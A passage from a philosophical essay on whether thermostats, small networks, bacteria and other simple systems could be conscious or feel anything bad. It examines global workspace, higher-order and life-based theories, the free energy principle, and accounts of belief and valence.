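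The third premise is the weak point. Herzog and colleagues write only that one "would not like to assign consciousness" to these networks, and nobody has evidence that they are or aren't conscious. The premise is the near-zero verdict on thermostats applied to a slightly different device. The small network argument may be a fair challenge to theorists who share that verdict, as most do, but it can't support the verdict.

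Doerig and colleagues think theorists face a trade-off. If theorists define their mechanism precisely, a small network will probably satisfy the definition, but if they leave it vague, nobody can tell which systems other than humans have it. Which problem higher-order theory faces depends on what counts as a higher-order thought. If it is just a second stage of computation that represents the first, many simple computer programs have one. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, the theorist must explain what makes something a thought and whether an octopus could have one.

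### A thermostat for four rooms

Suppose an engineer builds a controller for a house with four rooms. Each room has a sensor with its own small processor, which works out how far the room is from 20 °C. The processors compete to write to a shared register, a piece of memory with space for one entry. All four processors and the heating valves read the register. Another unit checks whether each entry still holds a minute later and records how often each room's entries have been correct. The bedroom sensor is next to a draughty window, so only three in ten of its entries have been correct.

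| Room | Temperature | Distance from 20 °C | Reliability | Distance × reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 19.6 °C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Kitchen | 21.0 °C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Bedroom | 18.2 °C | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Study | 19.1 °C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The bedroom is furthest from its target, so its reading enters the register first. The reliability unit marks the entry as doubtful and sends each processor a reliability score for its room. The processors multiply their rooms' original distances from target by these scores and compete again. This time the kitchen wins, and its valve closes because the room is too warm. A hobbyist could build this system with a cheap microcontroller.

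The controller now has the main parts of a global workspace: processors working in parallel, competition for limited space, and broadcast of the winner. It also has recurrent processing, because a later stage sends signals back and the processors rework the readings they already have. The reliability unit represents, roughly, that the register holds a bedroom reading and that such readings are right three times in ten. This is a representation of a representation, which satisfies higher-order theory if any second stage of this kind is enough.

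The controller comes closest to failing on attention schema theory. Its competition for the register counts as attention in Graziano's broad sense, but the reliability unit tracks the selected readings, not the selection itself. The engineer could add a counter that records which room has the register and predicts which will have it next. This would model attention in a thin, computational sense, but Graziano's theory requires a model that depicts attention as something intangible. Doerig and colleagues judge that the small network argument probably doesn't apply to the theory as it stands, because such a model plausibly requires a reasonable level of complexity. They warn that the argument might apply if Graziano defined the model in purely computational terms.

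According to Dehaene and Naccache, a conscious machine must be able to select a piece of information for deeper, flexible processing, and it must monitor itself and use what it finds in its reasoning. The four-room controller does monitor itself in a limited way. It is much less flexible than a person, because it can use an entry only to adjust the heating, whereas a person who notices the cold can mention it, remember it, wonder about the cause or ignore it. This difference is real but one of degree, since the engineer could connect the register to a display, an alarm and a daily log, and the theory doesn't specify how many uses are enough.

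### Accepting almost vanishing consciousness

A theorist can keep their theory by rejecting the third premise. According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme does this and accepts that even small networks have some "almost vanishing" consciousness. The four-room controller would then have a little consciousness too. The wall thermostat would still have none, since it has no recurrent processing in Lamme's sense.

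Herzog and colleagues reply with a version of the combination problem. They imagine connecting two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, and ask whether there would then be one consciousness, still two, or several new ones made up of different groups of neurons. The same question arises about people. Doerig and colleagues point out that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory needs a rule for which of them is the person. They add that the immune system and the nerves that regulate the internal organs could also count as having a workspace with broadcasting. A workspace theorist who accepted very small conscious networks might therefore have to attribute experience to some of the control loops in the body that we don't feel.

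Doerig and colleagues also object that any rule about which small networks are conscious must be arbitrary, because no experiment can test it. This is a good objection to claiming either that the four-room controller is definitely conscious or that it definitely isn't.

### Requiring more size or richness

Other theorists accept the third premise and add a condition to exclude small networks. Doerig and colleagues cite John Taylor, who claimed that full consciousness requires a network of many neurons. Doerig and colleagues answer that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the network behaves like a single neuron. They also suspect that any condition strong enough to exclude small networks would explain more about consciousness than the theory's original mechanism does.

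A size requirement would be less arbitrary if a theorist could explain what size contributes. Global workspace theory offers a partial explanation, because a workspace is useful when many modules need to share information. If each of *n* modules sends signals directly to all the others, they need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections. If they share information through a workspace, each module needs one connection in and one out, for a total of 2*n*. Three modules need 6 connections either way. Four need 12 without a workspace and 8 with one, and a hundred need 9,900 without and 200 with. A workspace therefore starts to reduce the number of connections at four modules, and the controller has four sensors. The saving keeps growing as modules are added, but no larger number stands out as a natural threshold for consciousness.

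Rich perception is another possible requirement for consciousness. Some philosophers hold that conscious perception has especially fine-grained content, such as the thousands of shades that people can see but have no words for. A register that holds the name of a room and one number has no such content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that consciousness requires rich perception. They imagine a person who has lost all visual experience but keeps the vague sense of knowing that accompanies thoughts and concepts, and judge that this person would still be conscious.

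That seems right, but the person in the example still has a human being's memories, concepts and ability to reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the same method elsewhere, taking a conscious person or system, changing one feature and asking whether consciousness would disappear. Consciousness may survive each change when everything else stays in place. As in the paradox of the heap, it doesn't follow that consciousness would survive the removal of all the features together.

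### Are these theories only about human brains?

A third reply is that the theories were never meant for devices. Birch distinguishes cautious from ambitious readings of them. On a cautious reading, global workspace theory describes what separates conscious from unconscious processing in a human brain, where much else is already present. On an ambitious reading, it describes what makes any system conscious. The evidence mostly supports the cautious reading, because the experiments compare stimuli that people notice with stimuli they miss. Such experiments can show that a hidden arrow did not reach the workspace, but not that a workspace would be conscious without the rest of the person.

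The cautious reading removes the problem of small networks, but it also removes an argument against the thermostat. If global workspace theory applies only to humans, the thermostat's lack of a workspace is no more evidence that it isn't conscious than its lack of a cortex is. The failures in the first table count against the thermostat only if at least some of the requirements hold for all systems.

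Between these readings there are many others, depending on how closely a system must resemble a human brain. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls the difficulty of choosing among them the specificity problem. Albantakis makes a similar complaint, that most theories lack the detail needed to judge an arbitrary physical system. The lists of requirements for a workspace that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare show how much depends on the choice:

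| Proposed requirement | Who proposed it | Does the four-room controller meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace has limited capacity | Patrick Butlin and colleagues | Yes, it holds one entry |
| All modules can use what is in the workspace | Butlin and colleagues | Yes |
| The set of modules can change over time | Arthur Juliani and colleagues | No, the sensors are fixed |
| The workspace has learned to translate between the modules' internal codes | Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai | No, it has learned no such thing |

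Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject three of these requirements and weaken the one about all modules to "sufficiently many". On limited capacity, they imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. Such a person would surely stay conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, treat limited capacity as a signature of conscious access. Experiments on ordinary people can't easily settle the disagreement, because everyone's workspace has limited capacity and nobody can enlarge one.

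### A further condition

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also answer what they call the small model objection. They argue that if global workspace theory is true, language agents (programs built around a language model) could become conscious with modest changes. The five-neuron network threatens their argument because it comes close to meeting the conditions they use.

They first observe that the objection affects nearly every theory that defines consciousness by what a system does. Scientists prefer simple theories, and simple systems can often meet a simple theory's conditions. A functionalist theory that escaped the objection would probably be more complex and therefore less attractive. This is fair, but it shows only that the problem is widespread.

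Their second, more useful answer is that anyone who rejects consciousness in small models must think some further condition is missing, so they should name it, give independent reasons for it and check which systems meet it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the capacities to represent, think and act as an agent. They also consider having a point of view, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connects with distinguishing the changes one causes from those that happen anyway. They argue that language agents have these capacities or could easily acquire them, and doubt that very small models have them.

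The last of these conditions doesn't separate the two cases as well as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. They say a language agent could meet it by keeping a list of the changes its own actions cause. The four-room controller could keep such a list too, recording that the kitchen cooled after its valve closed and that the bedroom cooled with no change to its valve. If a list is enough to give a language agent a point of view, it should be enough for the controller, and if the controller needs something more, the language agent may need it too.

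A theory based on learning might better withstand the small network argument. In *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, Aksyuk (2023) proposes that conscious contents are those that a system binds together into something new. A person who unexpectedly sees and hears a loud red car on the left combines its colour, sound, shape and place into a single item after one exposure, and can recall it later. Aksyuk claims that this theory meets the criteria of Doerig and colleagues. It would exclude both the wall thermostat and the four-room controller because neither forms new concepts, a reason that doesn't depend on their size. But in the mechanism he describes, spare units start to represent a combination of features when several unexpected ones persist together. A few feature detectors and one spare unit could do this on a small scale, so the small network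 argument would apply again.

As with Chalmers's challenge, critics should try to name the missing condition, but they can reasonably suspect one exists before they can name it. They hardly need that suspicion for the wall thermostat, which fails the stated requirements of all four theories. If even one of those requirements applies to every system, the thermostat is not conscious.

The four-room controller meets many of the same requirements, and most people would be just as sure that it feels nothing, despite its three extra sensors and some memory. Their confidence must therefore come mainly from an assumption left unstated in the theories, that a conscious system has to be much larger or richer than this. The assumption may well be true, but nobody has said how much larger or richer, or why. Someone equally confident about both devices may not have relied mainly on the theories to judge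 the thermostat either.

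## Theories that tie experience to life and self-maintenance

The four-room controller shares information, checks its own readings and acts on the result, but it isn't alive. Some researchers think this disqualifies it, because only systems that must keep regulating themselves to continue existing have experiences.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a prominent version of this claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. He allows that something could be alive without being made of carbon compounds.

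### Why life might matter

Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and uses the errors to correct its predictions. What a person sees is the brain's best guess about what caused the signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and temperature, but more to control them than to discover their causes. A prediction can serve as a set point, and the body then acts to bring the signal to the predicted value.

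Seth thinks these two uses of prediction help explain why experiences differ in character. We see objects laid out in space, which suits finding out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad, which suits keeping the body within safe limits. If he is right, we can't understand human experience without considering that humans have to keep themselves alive.

A machine might still have some other kind of experience, but Seth argues against this on the grounds that an organism's hardware can't be separated from what it does. The same program can run on a different chip, but a neuron constantly maintains itself, and some of its firing may prevent harmful chemicals from building up. He therefore doubts that silicon could reproduce the relevant activity. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get anything wet. A functionalist can reply that a computer running a chess program really does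 play chess, which Seth largely accepts. The two sides disagree about whether simulating experience would produce it, as with chess, or only model it, as with rain, and we can't settle that from the facts about neurons.

Seth also draws on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts and maintains the boundary around them. The chemicals in a cell, for example, make the membrane that holds them in. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts, and neither is a thermostat, which makes nothing.

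The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) argues that life brings with it a standard of better and worse. Bacteria swim towards sugar because it is food for them, and more of it is better than less. He argues that self-production alone doesn't create this standard. A cell that kept rebuilding itself but never responded to worsening conditions would carry on until they killed it. Thompson therefore adds what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, a system's ability to monitor and regulate its self-production according to whether conditions are getting better or worse. A thermostat does something like this monitoring and regulating, but it has no self-production for the temperature to help or harm. A room at 20 °C is better than one at 12 °C for the people in it, but not for the thermostat, which works equally well in both.

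### Feeling and bodily need

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects feelings with homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within the range it needs. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes his account, feelings signal that something needs repair and motivate living things to seek the best states for survival.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, holds that such feelings are the basic form of consciousness and that they arise in the upper brainstem. His evidence includes children born without a cerebral cortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families, and saw the children smile, laugh, arch their backs and cry in response to what was happening around them. By contrast, very small injuries to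 the core of the brainstem can cause a coma. Many neuroscientists reply that the brainstem only enables consciousness, as a power cable enables a television to show a picture. The children's behaviour is evidence against the view that experience needs a cortex, but the children cannot report what they feel.

Chalmers asks why any of the brain's functions should come with experience. Solms answers that Chalmers has been looking at the wrong functions, because people can perceive and learn unconsciously but can't have a feeling that they don't feel. The claim about feelings is true by definition, so it doesn't tell us whether a particular regulating mechanism produces a feeling, which is what we would need to know about a device.

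Solms's theory suggests why people feel a lack of air but not their blood-pressure reflex. According to Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, he identifies consciousness with felt uncertainty in prioritizing competing needs. The blood-pressure reflex has a standard response and seldom requires the person to do anything. Someone who can't breathe has to act, and the right action depends on whether they are underwater or in a smoky room.

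A wall thermostat has one variable and one response, so it has nothing to prioritize. The four-room controller is harder to exclude. Solms's mechanism adjusts precision, roughly the confidence given to each signal, and the controller's reliability scores serve much the same function. If the mechanism alone were enough, the small network argument would apply to his theory too. But in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) also use the minimal physical conditions for being alive, which they suggest are sufficient for attributing feeling when combined with an account of how consciousness arises from within. The controller isn't alive, so it doesn't meet those conditions.

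### Making the thermostat more like a body

A wall thermostat differs from a living body in what it regulates, who builds and repairs it, and where its set point comes from. An engineer could remove each difference, at least in imagination, to see whether the thermostat becomes a better candidate for feeling.

Within any normal range, the temperature of the room doesn't affect the thermostat's survival. But other devices do regulate something they depend on. A laptop measures its processor's temperature and turns on a fan or slows down before the heat can damage the chip, yet hardly anyone thinks the laptop feels hot. Seth accepts that a robot could have real, non-biological homeostasis, but he distinguishes this from autopoiesis.

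The thermostat also can't repair itself. Each time its contacts open, a small spark can erode them, and eventually someone has to replace the device. Suppose an engineer adds a tool that coats the contacts with fresh metal. This shouldn't change the verdict, because somebody else made the tool and it will wear out too. A cell also rebuilds the machinery that makes its repairs. To do the same, a thermostat would have to take in raw materials and continually remake all its parts, including its case and the machinery that does the remaking. It is much less obvious that such a device would feel nothing, perhaps because it might be alive. Seth would have no reason to exclude it for being a machine, but it would still need whatever separates conscious living things from other living things.

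The householder chose the thermostat's set point of 20 °C, but people don't choose their body temperature either. The important difference seems to be whose survival the set point serves. Natural selection favoured animals whose bodies held temperatures at which they could survive and reproduce, whereas the thermostat is set to 20 °C because that suits the householder. But if a factory kept copying whichever thermostats lasted longest, with small random changes to their settings, the settings would eventually serve the thermostats' own durability. It would be strange if one of these thermostats felt something while a physically identical one, set by hand, felt nothing.

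Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio propose building several of these features into one machine. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they argue that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Soft materials would give it a body that can be damaged, and deep learning could help it connect its internal condition with what it does. According to *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they say that today's robots lack feelings because nobody designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it.

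An engineer could give a thermostat a soft case that cracks in frost, sensors that detect the cracks, and a rule that turns up the heater in response. Cold would then be bad for the device in a way it isn't for an ordinary thermostat. But the sensors and the rule are more feedback control, and Man and Damasio don't explain what would turn a representation of damage into an experience of it. They write of an "artificial equivalent of feeling", which leaves open whether the machine would feel anything. I would count the fragile thermostat as a slightly better candidate for feeling than the ordinary one, but only because some theories treat vulnerability as a requirement for feeling.

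### The free energy principle and a steam engine

Seth's case also relies on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. To stay alive, an organism has to remain within a small range of states. A living person's core temperature is usually close to 37 °C, so a reading of 30 °C is improbable. Surprisal measures this improbability and equals −ln *p* for a reading of probability *p*. An organism that stays alive keeps its surprisal low on average.

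An organism can't measure surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its readings. But variational free energy, which depends only on the readings and on a model of their causes, is never lower than surprisal. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprisal low too. If the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, free energy is, apart from constants, half the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so more reliable signals count for more. For a single temperature *T*, a prediction of 20 °C and a precision of 1, this gives:

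*F* = ½(*T* − 20)²

*F* is 2 at 18 °C, 0.5 at 19 °C and 0 at 20 °C. A system can reduce *F* by changing its prediction or by changing the temperature. Friston's theory of active inference treats both as ways of reducing prediction error.

On this description, a thermostat predicts 20 °C and turns on the heater to make its prediction come true. The fit isn't perfect, because the wall thermostat leaves the heater on between 20.0 and 20.5 °C, where *F* rises again. But the description is easy to fix without changing the thermostat. One can say instead that the thermostat predicts 20.5 °C while the heater is on and 19.5 °C while the heater is off.

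In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) carried out this exercise in full for the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something skilfully without representing or computing anything.

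Near its steady speed, the engine obeys a simple equation:

d*ω*/d*t* = −(*k* sin *ψ*₀ / *I*)(*ψ* − *ψ*₀)

Here *ω* is the engine's speed, *ψ* is the angle of the arms and *ψ*₀ is their angle when the engine runs steadily. *I* is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, and *k* relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force. Baltieri and colleagues derived the same equation from active inference:

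1. Treat the governor as an agent that senses the angle of its arms and has a model of the engine. In the model, the sensed angle is a hidden state of the engine plus noise, and the hidden state returns to *ψ*₀ at a rate *α*.
2. Write down the free energy of this model, which combines the error in the sensed angle with the error in the predicted return to *ψ*₀.
3. Let the agent reduce its free energy by revising its estimate of the hidden state and by acting.
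4. Assume that *α* is very large. The estimate then settles at *ψ*₀ almost at once, so only the action still changes. Its rate of change is −*sπ*(*ψ* − *ψ*₀), where *π* is the precision of the sensed angle and *s* is how much an action changes that angle.
5. Set *s* to sin *ψ*₀ and *π* to *k*/*I*. The action then follows the same equation as the engine's speed.

The last step implies that a governor attached to a heavier flywheel senses its arms less precisely, even though nothing about the arms has changed. Baltieri and colleagues chose this value to make the equations match. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They consider it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the model belongs to whoever is describing the governor. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance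 from another electron before it moves.

According to Baltieri and colleagues, virtually any system fits a description of this kind. If conscious and unconscious systems fit it equally well, the fact that a thermostat fits it should not change how likely we think it is that the thermostat feels something.

### What defenders of the principle add

Defenders of the principle can accept all this. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, say that a governor *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, but does not *have* one. They think brains are better described as having models, and that this may matter for imagination, voluntary action and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. They would accept that a system has a model if this hypothesis led to new, testable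 predictions. It leads to none for the wall thermostat, because the strip's bending and the magnet's pull already explain when the contacts open and close.

Seth and colleagues also say that the distinction is a matter of degree. A digital controller that learned how fast a house loses heat, and used this to time the heating before breakfast, would have a model in at least a modest sense. Few people would think this made it conscious, so having a model is probably not enough either.

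In his later article, Seth adds life to his account. He suggests that the free energy in prediction and the free energy that drives metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing, which would make prediction in the brain continuous with the self-maintenance of its cells. He acknowledges that researchers dispute what this equivalence means. He also suggests that conscious experiences combine many signals from the body and the environment to guide actions that matter for survival, and that some living things may not need to do this.

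The replies to Seth's article mostly question whether these ideas justify a line around living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but thinks that extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to using the free energy principle and related ideas to restrict consciousness to biological systems. The governor supports these last two objections, since prediction error can't mark the boundary of life if a steam engine also minimizes it. Autopoiesis is a better candidate for that boundary, but then self-production is mostly what excludes the thermostat, and the mathematics of prediction adds little.

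*Diverse Intelligence* goes further and claims that the unexpected abilities of very minimal systems make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. This is a reason to be cautious about firm limits, but solving problems is weak evidence of experience, since pocket calculators do it too.

### Bacteria and plants

Bacteria already have everything that the imagined engineer tried to add to the thermostat:

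| System | Depends on what it regulates | Makes its own parts | Target serves its own survival | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall thermostat | No | No | No | Feels nothing |
| Laptop with a fan | Yes | No | Partly, since the owner wants it to last | Feels nothing |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably feels nothing |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Feels |

The bacterium and the mouse have the same entries in every column except the last, so people's confidence about mice must come from something else, such as a nervous system or much more flexible behaviour.

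A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing a random direction. If the concentration of food has been rising over the past few seconds, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it tends to keep going the right way. Chemical changes in its receptors serve as its memory of earlier concentrations. The wall thermostat does less, since it cannot tell whether the room is getting warmer or colder.

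The psychologist Arthur Reber and others think all this amounts to consciousness. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) hold that all awareness and sentience rest on general cell biology. *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* quotes the theory's claim that every living organism is conscious and self-aware and has experiences with valence. The biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, makes a related proposal that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane could be a physical basis for feeling, because metabolism maintains it and it reflects how the whole cell is doing.

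Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that a few molecular reactions, described by fairly simple equations, account for a bacterium's choice of direction and leave no place for consciousness. That explanation is a good reason not to treat the swimming as evidence of experience. But the claim that it leaves no place for consciousness goes too far, because Chalmers could say the same of a complete account of a brain. Robinson and colleagues also say that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to organisms with neurons and a brain. They are wrong about integrated information theory, which attributes some consciousness even to simple nonliving systems, as they note in their own summary.

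Their case is stronger on the abilities that Reber and his colleagues cite. Some bacteria seem to anticipate events, for instance by responding to a change in temperature as if a change in oxygen were about to follow. But no individual bacterium has to learn this, because natural selection can favour mutations that link the two responses. *Debunking a myth* similarly objects that supporters of cellular consciousness treat having sensory receptors as conscious perception; by that standard, a bimetallic strip would also perceive.

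Plants sense and respond to light, gravity and damage. Anaesthetics can reversibly suppress some of their responses, which supporters of plant consciousness take as a sign that plants feel pain. Robinson and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other parts that plant and animal cells share, so they should affect plants whether or not plants feel anything. Some plants make substances that anaesthetise animals, but their cells release these only after rupturing and dying, and neighbouring cells are protected from them, so the plant isn't numbing itself.

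Neither side can directly test whether a bacterium has experiences. The critics have shown that the behaviour of cells and plants gives little reason to attribute feelings to them, but they haven't shown that cells and plants have none. Most researchers who think life is necessary for experience therefore add another requirement. Robinson and colleagues require a brain of at least a certain complexity. Seth says there can be life without consciousness, but leaves open what else is needed.

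Even if Reber is right that living cells have experience, that gives no reason to think a thermostat does, because it has no living cells. Anyone who accepts one of these life-based theories should therefore be at least as doubtful about thermostats as about bacteria. If Seth's version is true, the probability that a thermostat feels anything is zero. But he says his case may be entirely wrong, and if life is not necessary for experience, the fact that a thermostat isn't alive does not rule out its feeling something.

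## Whether a thermostat wants anything, and whether an error signal could hurt

People often say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, or that it thinks the room is colder than it is. If a thermostat literally wants something, it has an unmet want when the room is cold. Unmet wants play a large part in human suffering, so perhaps a device with a goal has some of what suffering requires, even if it isn't alive.

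### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the best-known defence of this way of talking. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

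McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them. But the same three beliefs describe both a bimetallic thermostat and a digital one, even though the two share hardly any parts.

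He also describes a time when the upstairs of his house was too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Each guess pointed to a different part to check. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

The three beliefs don't fit the wall thermostat exactly. At 20.0 °C its contacts may be open or closed, depending on which threshold the room reached last, and they have no third position for "OK". If closed contacts mean the thermostat believes the room is too cold, it believes this at 20.0 °C while the room is warming but not while it is cooling. We could instead read the beliefs from the bend of the strip, but then the belief that the room is OK has no effect on the heater. McCarthy mentions another version, with one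 belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which is better. It is hard to see what could make any one of these descriptions correct.

### Searle's reply

The philosopher John Searle found it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he points out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and says that a "hunk of metal on the wall" isn't a candidate for any of this. He openly declines to argue the point. For him, the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't is one of the starting points for studying the mind, so any theory that denies it is false.

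The small network argument has the same weakness, because it too assumes a verdict on simple devices. But Searle also explains that we naturally describe tools as if our purposes were theirs, because tools are extensions of those purposes. This explanation fits the thermostat well, since someone who turns the dial from 20 to 18 changes what the device "wants" without giving it any reason to want something else.

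Searle also objects that if McCarthy is right, telephones and light switches have beliefs too, and a theory of mind can no longer tell minds from livers. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that this is a misunderstanding, because he ascribes beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly predict that the furnace goes off. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would invent a number system just to count a single object, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

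Much of this dispute is about the word "belief". McCarthy uses it for a state that represents how things are and guides action, and a thermostat arguably has one. Searle also requires that a belief be the kind of state that can be held nervously. McCarthy can make his case without showing that a thermostat feels anything.

### Who decides what a thermostat wants?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One assumes that a thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Used carelessly, the strategy works on anything. For example, one could predict that a lectern will stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett rejects this example because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put without attributing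 any beliefs to it.

The intentional stance is convenient but unnecessary for an engineer predicting a thermostat, but it is often the only method that works for predicting people, and Dennett thinks it picks out something real. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stock exchange. They would still miss that thousands of different finger movements and sounds all count as ordering the same shares.

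Dennett is willing to call a thermostat the simplest kind of believer, but he thinks its beliefs are barely about temperature. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and output. If an engineer gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, fewer and fewer interpretations of its states would fit, until they could hardly be about anything except heating a room. Dennett sees no single point between thermostat and person at which real belief begins.

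The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted an account that doesn't depend on anyone's stance. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, give his reason. Understanding thought requires a recipe for making it from ingredients that aren't already thoughts. Other people's interpretations are thoughts, so using them would be like making candy out of candy.

Dretske thought that an internal state represents something when it has the function of indicating it. Any bimetallic strip bends with the temperature, but a designer put the one in a thermostat there to indicate the room's temperature. It can therefore be wrong, as it is when someone holds a candle under it. Dretske thought evolution and learning can give animals' inner states such functions without a designer. By that standard the thermostat represents the temperature, but both this function and its target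 temperature come from people.

Even if the thermostat does want the room at 20 °C, it need not feel anything, because people have many wants that they don't feel. A student in dreamless sleep still wants to pass her exams. A passenger wants his suitcase to be on the same flight, but if it isn't, he doesn't feel bad until he finds out. Even finding out that a want is unmet may not hurt. Someone who would have preferred a dry day can notice the rain without distress. So an unmet want and the belief that it is unmet are not enough to make a feeling.

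The thermostat's goal doesn't make experience more likely either. Someone who thinks the device is conscious and someone who thinks it isn't will predict the same clicks from its beliefs and goal. The success of those predictions therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change either person's credence.

### What makes an experience unpleasant

If a thermostat has no experience, nothing can feel bad to it. Theories of valence take experience as given and are attempts to explain what makes some of it unpleasant. They therefore bear on the last term of the earlier formula, the chance that some of a thermostat's experience is bad, given that it has any.

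One group of philosophers, which includes Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez, compares pain to a command. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to protect the ankle or to stop whatever is wrong with it. A thermostat fits this description surprisingly well, since McCarthy remarks that it communicates only commands, and an error of 2 °C leads to the command to turn on the heater. But the thermostat also commands the heater to turn off, and if every command were unpleasant, the device would suffer whatever the temperature. A person can also disobey a pain, by walking on the ankle to catch a train, and the pain goes on. Nothing in a thermostat can refuse its signal, so the signal is closer to those the spinal cord sends to contract a muscle, which people don't feel as commands at all.

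Other philosophers, such as David Bain, think that an unpleasant pain represents a disturbance in the body as bad for the person who has it. They can point to people with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, who say that a pinprick hurts but smile at it and make little effort to avoid it. On this account, such people still detect the pinprick but no longer register it as bad for them. The thermostat's strip indicates how warm the room is, but it is doubtful that it also represents the cold as bad. It can hardly represent the cold as bad *for the thermostat*, since the cold does the thermostat no harm. The imaginary thermostat with a soft case that cracks in frost would be a better candidate.

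Another proposal connects feeling with reward. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its behaviour using a reward prediction error, the reward it received minus the reward it expected. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate their happiness after every two or three rounds of a gambling game, first with 26 volunteers in a laboratory and then with more than 18,000 people on their phones. The ratings depended less on how much people had won overall than on whether recent outcomes had exceeded their expectations.

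A thermostat's error signal is different from a reward prediction error. If the reward is minus the number of degrees from a 20 °C set point, a room at 18.5 °C gives a reward of −1.5. A system that predicted 18 °C expected a reward of −2, so its prediction error is −1.5 − (−2) = +0.5. A system that predicted 19 °C expected −1, so its prediction error is −0.5. The room is equally cold in both cases, but it is a pleasant surprise in the first and a disappointment in the second. A wall thermostat makes no predictions, so it can have neither. It also doesn't learn, so repeated cold mornings don't change how it responds.

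In 1990, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that feelings depend on two feedback loops. One reduces a person's distance to a goal, and the other checks whether that distance is shrinking fast enough. In their theory, progressing too slowly feels bad, even close to the goal, and progressing faster than required feels good, even far from it. An engineer could easily add the second loop to a digital controller. If a room should warm by 0.2 °C a minute but warms by only 0.1, the loop would register an error of 0.1 °C a minute.

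Carver and Scheier give a plausible account of when people feel better or worse. Because they were writing about people, they did not need to explain why falling behind should feel like anything, and the same is true of the other accounts. Someone who applies these accounts to a thermostat has to assume that the device has experiences, and even then only the command account gives it much chance of an unpleasant one. The bare experience that integrated information theory assigns to a two-part detector could not include a command, an evaluation or an expectation.

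### Reversing the sign

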